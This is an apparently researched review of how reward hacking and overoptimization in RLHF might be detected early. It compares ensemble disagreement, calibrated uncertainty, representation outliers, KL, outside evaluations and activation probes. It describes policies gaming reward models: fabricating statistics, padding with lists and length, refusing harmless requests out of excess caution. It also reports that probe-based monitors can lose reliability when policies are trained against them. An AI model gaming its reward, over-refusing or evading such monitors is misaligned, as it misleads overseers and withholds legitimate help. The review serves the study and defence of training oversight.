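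Zhang, Ton and colleagues came closest to testing an early warning in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024). They used a gold reward model with 13 billion parameters and a proxy and policy with 7 billion each, on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. They sampled the proxy's training labels from the gold model's probabilities and added random errors to 30% of the pairs. Then they ran PPO for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty, saving responses every ten steps and computing each response's proxy reward, gold reward and uncertainty.

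Their uncertainty uses the proxy's last layer and has almost the same form as that of the Bayesian linear head:

u = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where e is the embedding of the response. M adds up the embeddings of all the individual training responses, whereas H uses the differences within pairs. A feature that both responses in every pair share therefore counts as familiar in M, even though the comparisons say nothing about its value.

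On both datasets, u generally rose as the proxy and gold rewards diverged. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, chosen to need about as much memory as the single 7-billion-parameter proxy, tracked the gap less well. On the summaries, its uncertainty didn't rise steadily with the gap, and using five models instead of three didn't help.

The team also tried a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that here treats a response as uncertain if its embedding is far from those of 2,000 randomly chosen training responses. On the dialogues, it behaved much like the last-layer method. On the summaries, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the two rewards still agreed. The policy had apparently moved to unfamiliar responses that the reward model still scored correctly. Used as an alarm, the method would have stopped a run that was going well.

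The last-layer method did not give this false alarm, which Zhang and colleagues cite as their main reason for choosing it. But they chose it after seeing the gold rewards for the same runs, which makes the result less convincing. A developer with a new reward model and no gold rewards would not know which of the two curves to trust.

The theory behind the method also allows for missed errors. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, the reward's error is at most u plus a second term, which covers the part of the true reward that the last layer can't express through its embedding. They treat this second term as a constant and drop it. But the error from the invented statistics in the earlier example falls under this term, and it would grow as the policy used more of them.

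### Why a good penalty can be a poor warning

Even if u tracked the gap between proxy and gold reward perfectly, it would not be enough on its own to show when gold reward peaks. A developer could instead watch r − βu, a cautious estimate of quality, and stop training when it starts to fall. Suppose r is 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6 at steps 100, 200 and 300, and u is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. With β = 1 the estimate goes from 1.8 to 2.6 to 2.7, so training continues, but with β = 2 it goes from 1.6 to 2.2 to 1.8, so training stops. The right β depends on the actual size of the errors, and measuring that requires labels. *RewardUQ* set β to 2 for two of its methods and 0.5 for another, and Zhang and colleagues tried four values of b.

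A penalty is much less sensitive to such choices. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable strengths of the variance penalty worked. A penalty also doesn't need to act early. Suppose gold reward peaks at step 300 and u stays flat until step 400, then rises steeply. The penalty would keep the policy close to where it was at step 400, so the final gold reward would be only slightly below its peak. An alarm based on the same u would come 100 steps late.

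Penalizing u can help even if u contains no information about errors. If u is always 10% of the reward, subtracting 5u halves every reward, which in training with a KL penalty is the same as doubling the KL coefficient. The results of Coste and colleagues suggest that penalizing disagreement does more than this, since a stronger KL penalty alone reduced performance. But their comparison measures final gold reward and doesn't show when the disagreement appeared. Similarly, the lowest-score method of Ahmed and colleagues prevented overoptimization even though its probabilities were miscalibrated, with confident predictions right more often than stated.

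Using u as a penalty also weakens it as a warning. The policy learns to avoid responses with high uncertainty, so any exploitation that remains is the kind u doesn't detect. In Coste and colleagues' runs with noisy labels, the variance penalty held the rise in variance to about 20%. A developer who saw such a small rise couldn't tell whether the policy was safe or had found errors that the whole ensemble shares. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that these shared errors can't be estimated without information from outside the ensemble.

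Zhang and colleagues' training method, AdvPO, has the same limitation. It scores the policy with the plausible last layer of the reward model that is worst for the policy's average response, and it measures rewards relative to good reference responses. In AdvPO runs, uncertainty stayed stable and gold reward stayed high. This doesn't show that uncertainty stays low in healthy runs generally, because AdvPO trains the policy to keep it low.

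In a second set of experiments, with reward models trained on human preferences, GPT-4 and human annotators compared the resulting policies.

| Comparison | Dialogues, won / lost | Summaries, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on last-layer uncertainty against ordinary PPO | 33.5% / 27% | 50% / 30% |
| AdvPO against ordinary PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| AdvPO against PPO with the same reference responses | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |

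The last row shows the effect of uncertainty alone, which on summaries is much smaller than the effect in the row above. With 200 dialogues and 100 summaries, neither difference in the last row is clearly larger than chance could explain.

These experiments also include the only case in which uncertainty helped decide when to stop. For ordinary PPO, the team kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts. For AdvPO, they kept one with a high reward and no continuous increase in uncertainty. A developer might use an early warning this way, but the two policies also differed in their training. A direct test would apply both stopping rules to the same PPO runs, with the threshold fixed on earlier runs, and compare the gold rewards of the chosen checkpoints. It would also need runs in which the policy improves to the end, to count how often the uncertainty rule stops too soon.

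## Why can reward models agree and still be wrong?

Disagreement within an ensemble reveals an error only if some members don't make it. The members of most reward model ensembles start from the same pretrained language model and are trained on the same comparisons, so they may well make the same mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether more varied members would help.

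### Ensembles with different pretraining

They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Versions of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size and task. From these they built two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a finetune ensemble all come from one pretrained model, while each member of a pretrain ensemble comes from a different one.

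The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when each was used to pick the best of 64 summaries. Two reward models built from the same pretrained model picked the same summary 43% of the time, and two built from different pretrained models did so only 26% of the time. Picking the best of 64 raised the average score from the reward model used to pick by 2.21. Scores from reward models that shared its pretraining rose by 89% of that amount, and scores from the others by 76%. An ensemble whose members share pretraining (a finetune ensemble) therefore misses part of the overestimate that an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately (a pretrain ensemble) detects.

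A larger reward model, trained on the same comparisons, measured quality. It scored the best-of-64 summary higher than one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose it, 87.3% when a finetune ensemble did and 90.0% when a pretrain ensemble did. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores. The table shows the larger model's average score for summaries after reinforcement learning, where a lower KL coefficient means harder optimization.

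| Reward used in training | 220 million, KL coefficient 0.1 | 220 million, 0.01 | 770 million, 0.03 | 770 million, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | −0.40 | −1.78 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Finetune ensemble | −0.39 | −1.31 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Pretrain ensemble | −0.37 | −0.82 | 1.85 | 2.04 |

With the smallest reward models, harder optimization lowered quality in every case. At 770 million parameters, quality kept improving only with the pretrain ensemble. Scores from a prompted language model that was not trained on the comparisons showed more overoptimization than scores from the larger reward model. An evaluator trained on the same data as the reward models can therefore miss their errors.

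### Failures that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at how the policies' responses changed when they trained against pretrain ensembles with 770 million parameters per member.

- In dialogues, about 8% of the responses in the preference data contained lists, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses did.
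- Reddit summaries became twice as long, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled. In the preference data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
- News summaries, scored for factual consistency, became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vaguer summary has fewer facts to get wrong.

Training against individual members of the ensemble produced similar changes in the responses. The ensemble couldn't prevent these changes because all its members scored the changed responses highly. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close calls but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

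Some of these shared errors probably come from the preference data, which new pretraining seeds don't change. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that preferred responses in preference datasets tend to be longer, so reward models can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a bias linked to the language models that wrote much of the public preference data, and predicts that it will affect any reward model trained on that data.

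During reinforcement learning, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak. An alarm based on disagreement might therefore have gone off in some of these runs, but because of errors on which the models differed, not because of the lists or the extra length.

### Shared and specific errors

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab work out which errors averaging removes and which errors disagreement measures. They first put all the reward models' scores on a common scale. They call this step calibration, but it doesn't make the models' probabilities match observed frequencies. Leaving out constants that are the same for every response to a prompt, model j's score is

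r_j = q + c + u_j,

where q is the response's true quality, c is an error that all the models share, and u_j is an error specific to model j. The shared error can differ between responses. For example, it could be a bonus for lists.

If these errors are independent of each other and there are J models, then

- error variance of the mean score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J;
- expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

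Disagreement here is the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean. It measures only the errors specific to each model, and averaging the scores reduces only those errors. Any error the models share remains in the mean in full and adds nothing to the disagreement.

Suppose five reward models each have an error variance of 1, and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8. The shared error then has a variance of 0.8, and each model's specific error has a variance of 0.2. Averaging the models reduces the variance from specific errors to 0.04, so the mean's error variance is 0.84, but the expected disagreement is only 0.16. Averaging J models with correlation ρ reduces error variance as much as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models, or about 1.2 here.

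| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.8, a thousand of them are worth only 1.25 independent ones.

In every row, the mean's error variance and the disagreement add up to 1. So for a given total error, more disagreement means a more accurate mean, whereas an alarm based on disagreement relies on the opposite being true. Rising disagreement is a bad sign only if the total error is rising too. If the policy learns to write lists that all five models overrate by 3, the error of the mean rises by 3 while the disagreement stays at 0.16.

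### Why scores alone can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores can detect such an error without further information. The proof takes one line. Let e_j = c + u_j be model j's total error, and let h be any function of the response. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every model's error. Each score becomes

(q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j = r_j,

so nothing has changed. The two cases have the same average score, the same disagreement and the same trends over training, but the true quality differs by h.

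Suppose five reward models all give response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 0. A may really be better by 2, or both responses may have a quality of 1, with every model overrating A by 1 and underrating B by 1. The scores fit both explanations equally well, so telling them apart requires either outside evidence about quality or an assumption about how the errors behave.

### How best-of-K exploits the shared error

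When a system keeps the highest-scoring of K responses, the winner's error is at most the largest of the K errors. Afrin and Shihab assume that the tails of the mean score's error are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. For any positive number λ, the expected largest error is then at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. The λ that makes this smallest gives

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K).

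The winner's expected shortfall in quality, compared with the best of the K responses, is at most twice this amount.

For the five models with a correlation of 0.8, v is 0.84, so the bound on the overstatement is 2.2 for K = 16 and 3.1 for K = 256. For five independent models, v is 0.20, and the bounds at the same values of K are 1.1 and 1.5. The bound for the independent models doesn't reach 2.2 until K is above 100,000.

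The bound gives a maximum for the damage but doesn't predict when quality will peak, and it doesn't hold for heavy-tailed errors. Estimating v also requires knowing the shared error, which can't be determined from the scores. The bound extends to searches that adapt to earlier scores only if the errors still average zero given everything that came before. Reinforcement learning can break this condition because it moves the policy toward responses that the reward models overrate.

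### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab then measured these quantities for public reward models. They drew responses from two small language models and measured quality with a held-out reward model from another family. An ensemble of four reward models from three families was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In best-of-32, replacing a single reward model with this ensemble made the winner's score more realistic but didn't lead to much better responses. It reduced the winner's overstatement by 33% and 46% for the two language models, but reduced the shortfall in quality by only 10% and 16%.

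The figure of 1.5 may be too low, because the held-out reward model also makes errors, which enter the measured error of every ensemble member and look like a shared error. In a simulation with a true v of about 0.62, a measure of quality with a noise variance of 0.5 raised the estimate to 1.12. Using two measures with independent noise brought the estimate back to 0.62. Such a pair is hard to find in practice. Two held-out reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

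A second audit used math problems with an answer key and a language model that solved only 3% of them per attempt. Choosing the candidate with the highest mean score from five reward models gave a correct answer on 10.0% of 120 test problems, although 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among their 32 candidates. The best single reward model gave 7.5%. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean gave 10.8%, or one more problem. None of the alternatives was clearly better than the mean.

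### Uncertainty after conservative training

*Pessimism's Paradox* reports a case in which disagreement among reward models and damage did rise together. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at three levels of conservatism, where a higher level keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each version against the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models and measured its accuracy on math problems. To measure damage, they compared reward and accuracy, each relative to its starting value, and added up the gap whenever reward was higher.

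| Conservatism | Damage | Ensemble standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| Middle | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| High | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Damage more than tripled from the middle to the high level of conservatism, but the ensemble's standard deviation rose by only 3%. A threshold on disagreement would hardly have separated these two runs. The policies' responses also moved slightly closer to the reward models' training data as conservatism increased, so an alarm based on distance from that data would have ranked the runs in the wrong order.

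This evidence is weak. By chance alone, three runs would fall in increasing order one time in six. On this relative scale, reward was below accuracy most of the time, so the damage figures come from brief exceptions. In the low-conservatism run, the gap reached −3 million, probably because the measure divides by a starting accuracy that can be close to zero. The proposed explanation also has problems. The paper states that conservatism reduces the variety of the policy's responses, but its own proof shows the opposite, and the measured variety was nearly the same in all three policies. It concludes that responses far from the training data are to blame, although the distances it reports decreased.

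### More diverse members

Ensemble members with less in common should share fewer errors, and the pretrain ensembles did outperform the finetune ensembles. The best measurements of how much diversity can help come from panels of prompted language models, not trained reward models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

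Larger panels bring little improvement. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were still worth only about two independent votes by the same measure. Choosing members more carefully worked better than adding more. In panels of five or seven, replacing up to two strong but redundant judges with less accurate ones increased a measure of diversity by 25–56% and accuracy by 0.1–1.1 points. The team also constructed an example in which greater diversity made the panel's average less accurate.

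Using the most capable models as judges doesn't prevent shared errors either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on preference pairs from RewardBench. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's labels, which make up a larger share of apparent errors when judges are rarely wrong.

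The errors of frontier judges and small open models were barely correlated (0.07), so adding five open models to six frontier judges raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. The open models were right only 66% of the time on average, so much of the new disagreement must reflect their own mistakes. An alarm based on that disagreement could go off often in training runs without overoptimization.

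All three studies used fixed sets of examples, so they don't show how common shared errors become once optimization selects for them.

### Assumptions about the errors

Another way around the identification result is to assume something about the structure of the errors. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that quality is the strongest influence all judges share, while biases such as a preference for long answers are weaker or affect only some judges. Its method, which needs no labels, looks for the main patterns in how the judges' scores vary together, treats the strongest as quality and discounts the others. On 12 benchmarks it reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining scores.

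CARE also resisted some attempts to fool the judges. When an answer was only the words "Thought process:", a majority vote accepted it as correct 67% of the time and CARE never did. When the answer was only "Step by step", CARE still accepted it 39% of the time, compared with 57% for the majority vote.

Optimization can undermine the assumption that quality is the strongest shared influence on the scores. Suppose that, early in training, differences in quality contribute a variance of 1.0 to the scores and differences in length contribute 0.3. Later the policy writes responses of similar quality but very different lengths, so quality contributes 0.2 and length 0.5. The method would then treat length as quality. When the assumption is in doubt, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of examples rated by people. In the math audit by Afrin and Shihab, a version of CARE picked a correct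 answer 9.2% of the time, slightly less often than the plain mean.

### Outside checks

Outside evidence can expose a shared error if its source doesn't make the same error. An answer key meets this condition, but another reward model trained on the same comparisons may not. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share.

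Finding a shared error is much easier than guaranteeing that none remains. Afrin and Shihab derived a guaranteed limit on the winner's error that doesn't assume normal tails. They applied it to 80 pairs of math answers, using an answer key and a held-out reward model. In all 855 combinations of reward models, scoring rules and K, the limit was no tighter than the full range of possible errors. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs. An early warning doesn't need a guarantee this strict, so it can work with far fewer labels.

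### What this means for a single calibrated reward model

The identification result also applies to a single reward model. Its score is q + e, where q is the quality and e is the error, so adding h to q and subtracting it from e leaves the score unchanged. Margins, stated probabilities and distances between embeddings are also unchanged, because they depend only on the reward model and the text.

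Calibration provides some outside evidence about a reward model because it is measured against human labels. Those labels limit what h can be, but only for responses like the ones people compared. Suppose the reward model is calibrated on the starting policy's responses, and the policy then learns to invent statistics. The reward model gives each new response an 80% chance of beating a reference response. The old labels are consistent with people preferring the new responses 80% of the time or only 30% of the time.

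The identification result rules out certainty, but unlabeled signals can still be useful. If ensemble disagreement had risen before gold reward declined in many earlier runs, a developer would have good reason to expect the same in the next one. This expectation relies on outside evidence from those runs and on the assumption that the next run will fail in a similar way.

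## How does calibration compare with other warning signals?

Some warning signals, such as KL divergence, are easier to measure than calibration, and others, such as an outside evaluation of the policy, are more direct. No signal computed only from the responses and their scores can guarantee that quality is still rising, so a developer has to judge each one by how well it has worked in real runs.

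### KL divergence and the distribution of rewards

Most training code already computes the KL divergence from the starting policy, so monitoring it takes almost no extra computation. However, it measures how much the policy's responses have changed, not whether the change did harm. Suppose the starting policy opened 1% of its responses with "Certainly" and ended 1% with an invented statistic. If training raises either share to 100% and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6.

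A higher KL divergence can accompany better responses. The method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* moved policies further from their starting point than ordinary training did. With Llama-3-8B, it also raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, from 28.4% to 34.5%. An alarm set at a fixed KL divergence could have stopped the better run first. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), concludes that overoptimization occurs even under strict KL limits, so a low value doesn't prove safety either.

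A threshold learned from one run may also fail on the next. *SimHack* (2026) defined the onset of reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the reward, as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack the reward. The same starting policy behaved very differently under different training settings, and the onset varied even between repeated runs with identical settings. SimHack predicts the onset from a few reference runs before a new run starts, rather than monitoring the new run as it trains.

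A developer can also watch the average and spread of the rewards. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the reward and KL curves, even together, don't show a decline, so it goes unnoticed until someone runs a separate evaluation. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that in one run with a 2-billion-parameter model, the reward kept rising while the score from a trusted evaluator fell, and the rate of reward hacking reached 42.6%.

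The spread of rewards is an ambiguous warning signal. It narrows when a policy converges on one template, but it also narrowed late in the successful runs in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, as the responses became more alike. A reward model may also give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, an example from the survey by Wang and colleagues, so replacing the proof with the fabricated argument would leave the distribution of rewards unchanged.

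Developers can still use high rewards to choose which responses to check. In the multimodal runs, responses that earned more reward than the starting policy's were more likely to show hacking than responses overall. Identifying the bad ones requires an outside judgment.

### Outliers in a reward model's representation

Two responses with the same reward can have very different representations inside the reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) uses these representations to look for overoptimization.

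Their reward model, InfoRM, has an information bottleneck. An encoder turns each response into a list of 128 or 256 numbers with some random noise, and a small network turns that list into the reward. Training minimizes

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + β · (K(chosen) + K(rejected)),

where K is the KL divergence between a response's noisy representation and a standard normal distribution. (This is separate from the policy's KL divergence.) Any information about the response makes K larger, so training tends to keep only the features that help predict preferences.

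The monitor then works in four steps.

1. Encode many responses from the starting policy and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
2. For each response from the current policy, with representation s, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). This counts a movement more heavily in directions where the starting policy's responses vary little.
3. Convert D² into a p-value, the chance that an ordinary response would be at least this far from the mean. If the starting representations are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the representation has dimensions.
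4. Count the responses with a p-value below 0.01. Their share is the Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP.

The distance has almost the same form as the uncertainty u of a Bayesian linear head. Miao and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, penalizing the distance amounts to training the policy on the lowest reward still plausible given the data.

With 128 dimensions, D² averages 128 for ordinary responses, and the cutoff for an outlier is about 168. To see how MOP responds to gradual change, suppose training shifts every response's representation in the same direction.

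| Shift, in standard deviations | Average D² | MOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 1% |
| 2 | 132 | 2% |
| 4 | 144 | 9% |
| 6 | 164 | 40% |

Even if the policy drifts steadily, MOP stays low for a while and then climbs steeply. The average squared distance (D²) rises sooner. In a sample of 1,000 responses, a shift of 2 standard deviations raises it by almost eight standard errors. But it would also increase with harmless drift.

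### Evidence for the outlier measure

Miao and colleagues used PPO to train policies from four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and examined responses to prompts from 15 datasets. With an ordinary reward model and no KL penalty, the policies' win rates against the models they started from, as judged by GPT-4, dropped markedly late in training. MOP was low early in these runs and rose sharply later.

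Training on InfoRM's rewards removed the decline on helpfulness prompts and reduced it on harmlessness prompts. Adding a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance kept MOP low throughout. A KL penalty also prevented the decline with the ordinary reward model. With Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting policy beat the one trained on InfoRM alone on harmlessness prompts, winning 38% of comparisons and losing 30%.

The outlier measure (MOP) was also consistent with GPT-4's judgments of the best settings. MOP rose sharply late in training when β was below 0.1, and β = 0.1 gave the highest win rate. This supports a link between outliers and quality across runs.

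A developer can't just apply the test to an existing reward model, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Even in InfoRM's representation, Euclidean and cosine distance did not separate hacked responses from other responses. However, a developer can train with an ordinary reward model and use InfoRM only as a monitor, as some of the runs did. Both reward models in those runs had learned from the same comparisons, so they may share errors.

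The evidence also depends on how the team identified hacked responses. They had no gold reward, so they asked GPT-4 to label a response as hacked if it met at least one of three conditions:

- it severely repeats itself;
- it refuses an ordinary request out of excessive caution;
- it strays far from the question.

These failures are conspicuous, so a response that repeats one sentence or refuses a harmless request is likely to look unusual to a reward model. A fluent answer with invented statistics meets none of the conditions, so GPT-4 would probably have labeled it normal. The results therefore show that three obvious kinds of hacking produce outliers, but not whether subtle kinds do. GPT-4 also judged the comparisons behind the win rates, so the labels and the win rates may miss the same errors.

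### Does the outlier share rise early enough?

Miao and colleagues write that the sharp rise in MOP coincides with the appearance of outliers, which is true by definition because MOP is the share of outliers. They don't report whether MOP rises before the win rate peaks. Both the rise in MOP and the drop in the win rate occur late in training, so the published evidence is at least as consistent with MOP rising during the decline as before it.

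In runs with Llama-2-7B and the ordinary reward model, MOP was used to stop training early. On two datasets, the stopped policy had a much higher win rate than the policy from the full run, and it also did better than one trained with a KL penalty. The signal therefore came early enough to preserve much of the policy's quality.

MOP's stopping point could still have come after the peak. Once a run has declined substantially, almost any stopping point between the peak and the end gives a better policy than the final step. A harder test would compare MOP with a fixed stopping step learned from earlier runs.

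### Stopping when an outside score falls

The most direct signal is a score from an evaluation that is not used in the reward, such as a benchmark with known answers or a win rate judged by people. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule based on this kind of score for companies whose customers share computers for fine-tuning. The rule stops a run after the score falls at two consecutive checks and keeps the best earlier checkpoint.

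The EvalStop team trained no language models and tested the method only on artificial training curves, which a program generated for 200 jobs, about 80% of them RLHF runs. In about 60% of the RLHF runs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.1 to 0.3. In the rest, it rose to the end, apart from random noise. In the table, precision is the share of stopped jobs that were overoptimized, recall is the share of overoptimized runs that the rule stopped, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other jobs that it stopped.

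| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalStop | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every RLHF run at 65% of its length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The design of the simulator largely determines these results. A simulated run counts as overoptimized if it is programmed to make the score fall, which is exactly what EvalStop checks for. The training loss levels off at the same point, on average, whether or not a run is overoptimized, so it can't distinguish the two cases, and the loss rule is no more precise than stopping every RLHF run. The rule's low recall in the simulator isn't evidence of how informative loss curves are in real training.

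The false-positive rate also looks better than it should, because it includes simpler fine-tuning jobs that the rule rarely stops. Stopping every RLHF run would give a rate of only 64.5% by this measure. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, EvalStop's rate works out to about 2.3%.

Noise in the evaluation matters more. When its standard deviation was 0.05, precision fell to 91.3% and recall to 88.9%. At 0.12, they were 81.1% and 69.6%. The simulated noise was independent from one check to the next, but Zhang and colleagues expect correlated noise to cause more false alarms. They say the main missing validation is a test on records of real training runs.

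EvalStop can't give an early warning because it needs two declines after the peak. With checks every 15% of a run and a peak at 65%, these declines would typically come at 75% and 90%, when the run is nearly over. EvalStop reduced the share of compute used after the peak only from 34.5% to 26.9%. Checking every 5% reduced the share to 17.6% but required three times as many evaluations.

If a developer saves checkpoints, a late alarm mostly wastes compute, because the best policy is still available. On-policy calibration error therefore has to work very well to be worth using, especially since it requires outside judgments.

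### Reading the policy's hidden states

The policy's internal activations, or hidden states, are another source of information. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found that pairs of responses with different preference labels had less similar hidden states than pairs with the same label, and that this gap widened in deeper layers. However, the paper's method doesn't use this pattern as a warning signal.

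*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) builds a detector for reward hacking. The researchers fine-tuned one version of a language model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They then trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart by their hidden states, and used it to estimate the probability that a response is a hack. The detector needs labeled examples in advance but no new labels during training, and it may miss hacks unlike those examples.

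Training a policy against such a detector can make the detector less reliable. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) penalized policies when a probe, a simple classifier of hidden states, predicted a prohibited tool call in an arithmetic puzzle. The penalty suppressed these calls, but the original probe sometimes became less reliable. Fitting a new probe restored the detection score to 0.97–0.98 out of 1 at every checkpoint.

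Refitting requires labeled examples, and this test used responses the original model had written. The test shows that later policies still represented known hacks in a detectable way, but it doesn't show that the probe would recognize a hack that emerged during training.

### Drift toward one dimension of quality

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) uses a reward model that compares responses along three learned dimensions instead of one. The paper measures how much the current responses to a prompt vary along each dimension, as a share of the total variance. Drift is the KL divergence between the current shares and those at the start of training. If each dimension starts with a third of the variance, drift reaches 0.2 when one dimension accounts for about 64%.

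When drift exceeds 0.2, a controller gives less weight to the dominant dimension and strengthens the KL penalty. Computing drift requires no new labels. Unlike the EvalStop team, Umer and colleagues tested their method in real training runs, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Epoch | Win rate, controller off | Drift, controller off | Win rate, controller on |
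|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7% | 0.02 | 49.8% |
| 2 | 55.9% | 0.04 | 54.0% |
| 3 | 52.8% | 0.11 | 56.5% |
| 4 | 51.5% | not reported | 56.8% |
| 5 | 47.8% | 0.27 | 56.5% |

Without the controller, the win rate had fallen by 3 points by the end of epoch 3, when drift was still well below 0.2. With a smaller reward model, the win rate was also falling when drift was 0.18. Judging by these end-of-epoch values, an alarm set at a drift of 0.2 would have come after the decline began.

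With the controller set to act at a lower threshold of 0.05, the win rate after three epochs was only 52.4%, about the same as with no controller. Umer and colleagues explain that healthy training also concentrates variance on the dimensions that matter for the prompts, so acting too early suppresses real improvement.

The controller still helped with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4, although drift without it was only 0.11 at the end of epoch 3. Either drift rose much higher for short periods within an epoch, or part of the improvement was chance variation between runs. Drift wouldn't reveal a flaw that the policy exploits equally along all three dimensions, or one that the reward model doesn't represent.

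### A comparison without a common test

No published study appears to have compared calibrated confidence with all of these signals on the same training runs. Miao and colleagues compared InfoRM with ensembles by the quality of the resulting policies, not by how early ensemble disagreement or MOP rose. The table therefore combines results from different policies, reward models and measures of quality, so it can't be used to rank the signals by how early they warn.

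| Signal | Labels needed | Evidence on timing | Known blind spots | Tests in real training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | A held-out set once, none during training | No evidence of early warning; confidence against a fixed reference rises with the reward | Exploits that produce large margins | Human comparisons showed overconfidence after heavy optimization; no test as an alarm |
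| On-policy calibration error | Fresh labels at every check | None from runs that declined | Harmless gaps, such as those caused by harder prompts | Math runs in which the policy kept improving |
| Ensemble disagreement | None during training | Rose over runs without a penalty; no lead time established | Errors that all members share | Yes, with gold reward models |
| Representation distance (InfoRM) | Preference data to train InfoRM, none during training | Rose late, around the time of the decline; no lead time reported | Features the representation leaves out; subtle hacks untested | Yes, with four language models; early stopping with one |
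| KL divergence | None | Rises in healthy and failing runs; its value at the peak varies | Can't distinguish harmful from harmless change | Yes, in many studies |
| Outside evaluation | Human labels, an answer key or a trusted judge at every check | Shows a decline only after the peak | Qualities it doesn't measure; noise | Real runs have revealed declines this way; EvalStop's stopping rule has only simulated tests |

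## How many fresh labels would a calibration check need?

At each check, a developer could measure on-policy calibration error in four steps.

1. Have the current policy write one response to each of a set of prompts.
2. Pair each response with a fixed reference response, and record the reward model's stated probability q that people prefer the policy's response.
3. Ask annotators, who see neither the scores nor which response is which, to pick the better one. Y is 1 if they pick the policy's response and 0 otherwise.
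4. Average q − Y over all pairs to get the signed gap.

### How many labels reveal a gap?

If the policy wins about half of the comparisons, a 95% interval for the signed gap is about ±0.10 with 100 labels and ±0.05 with 400. Halving the interval takes four times as many labels.

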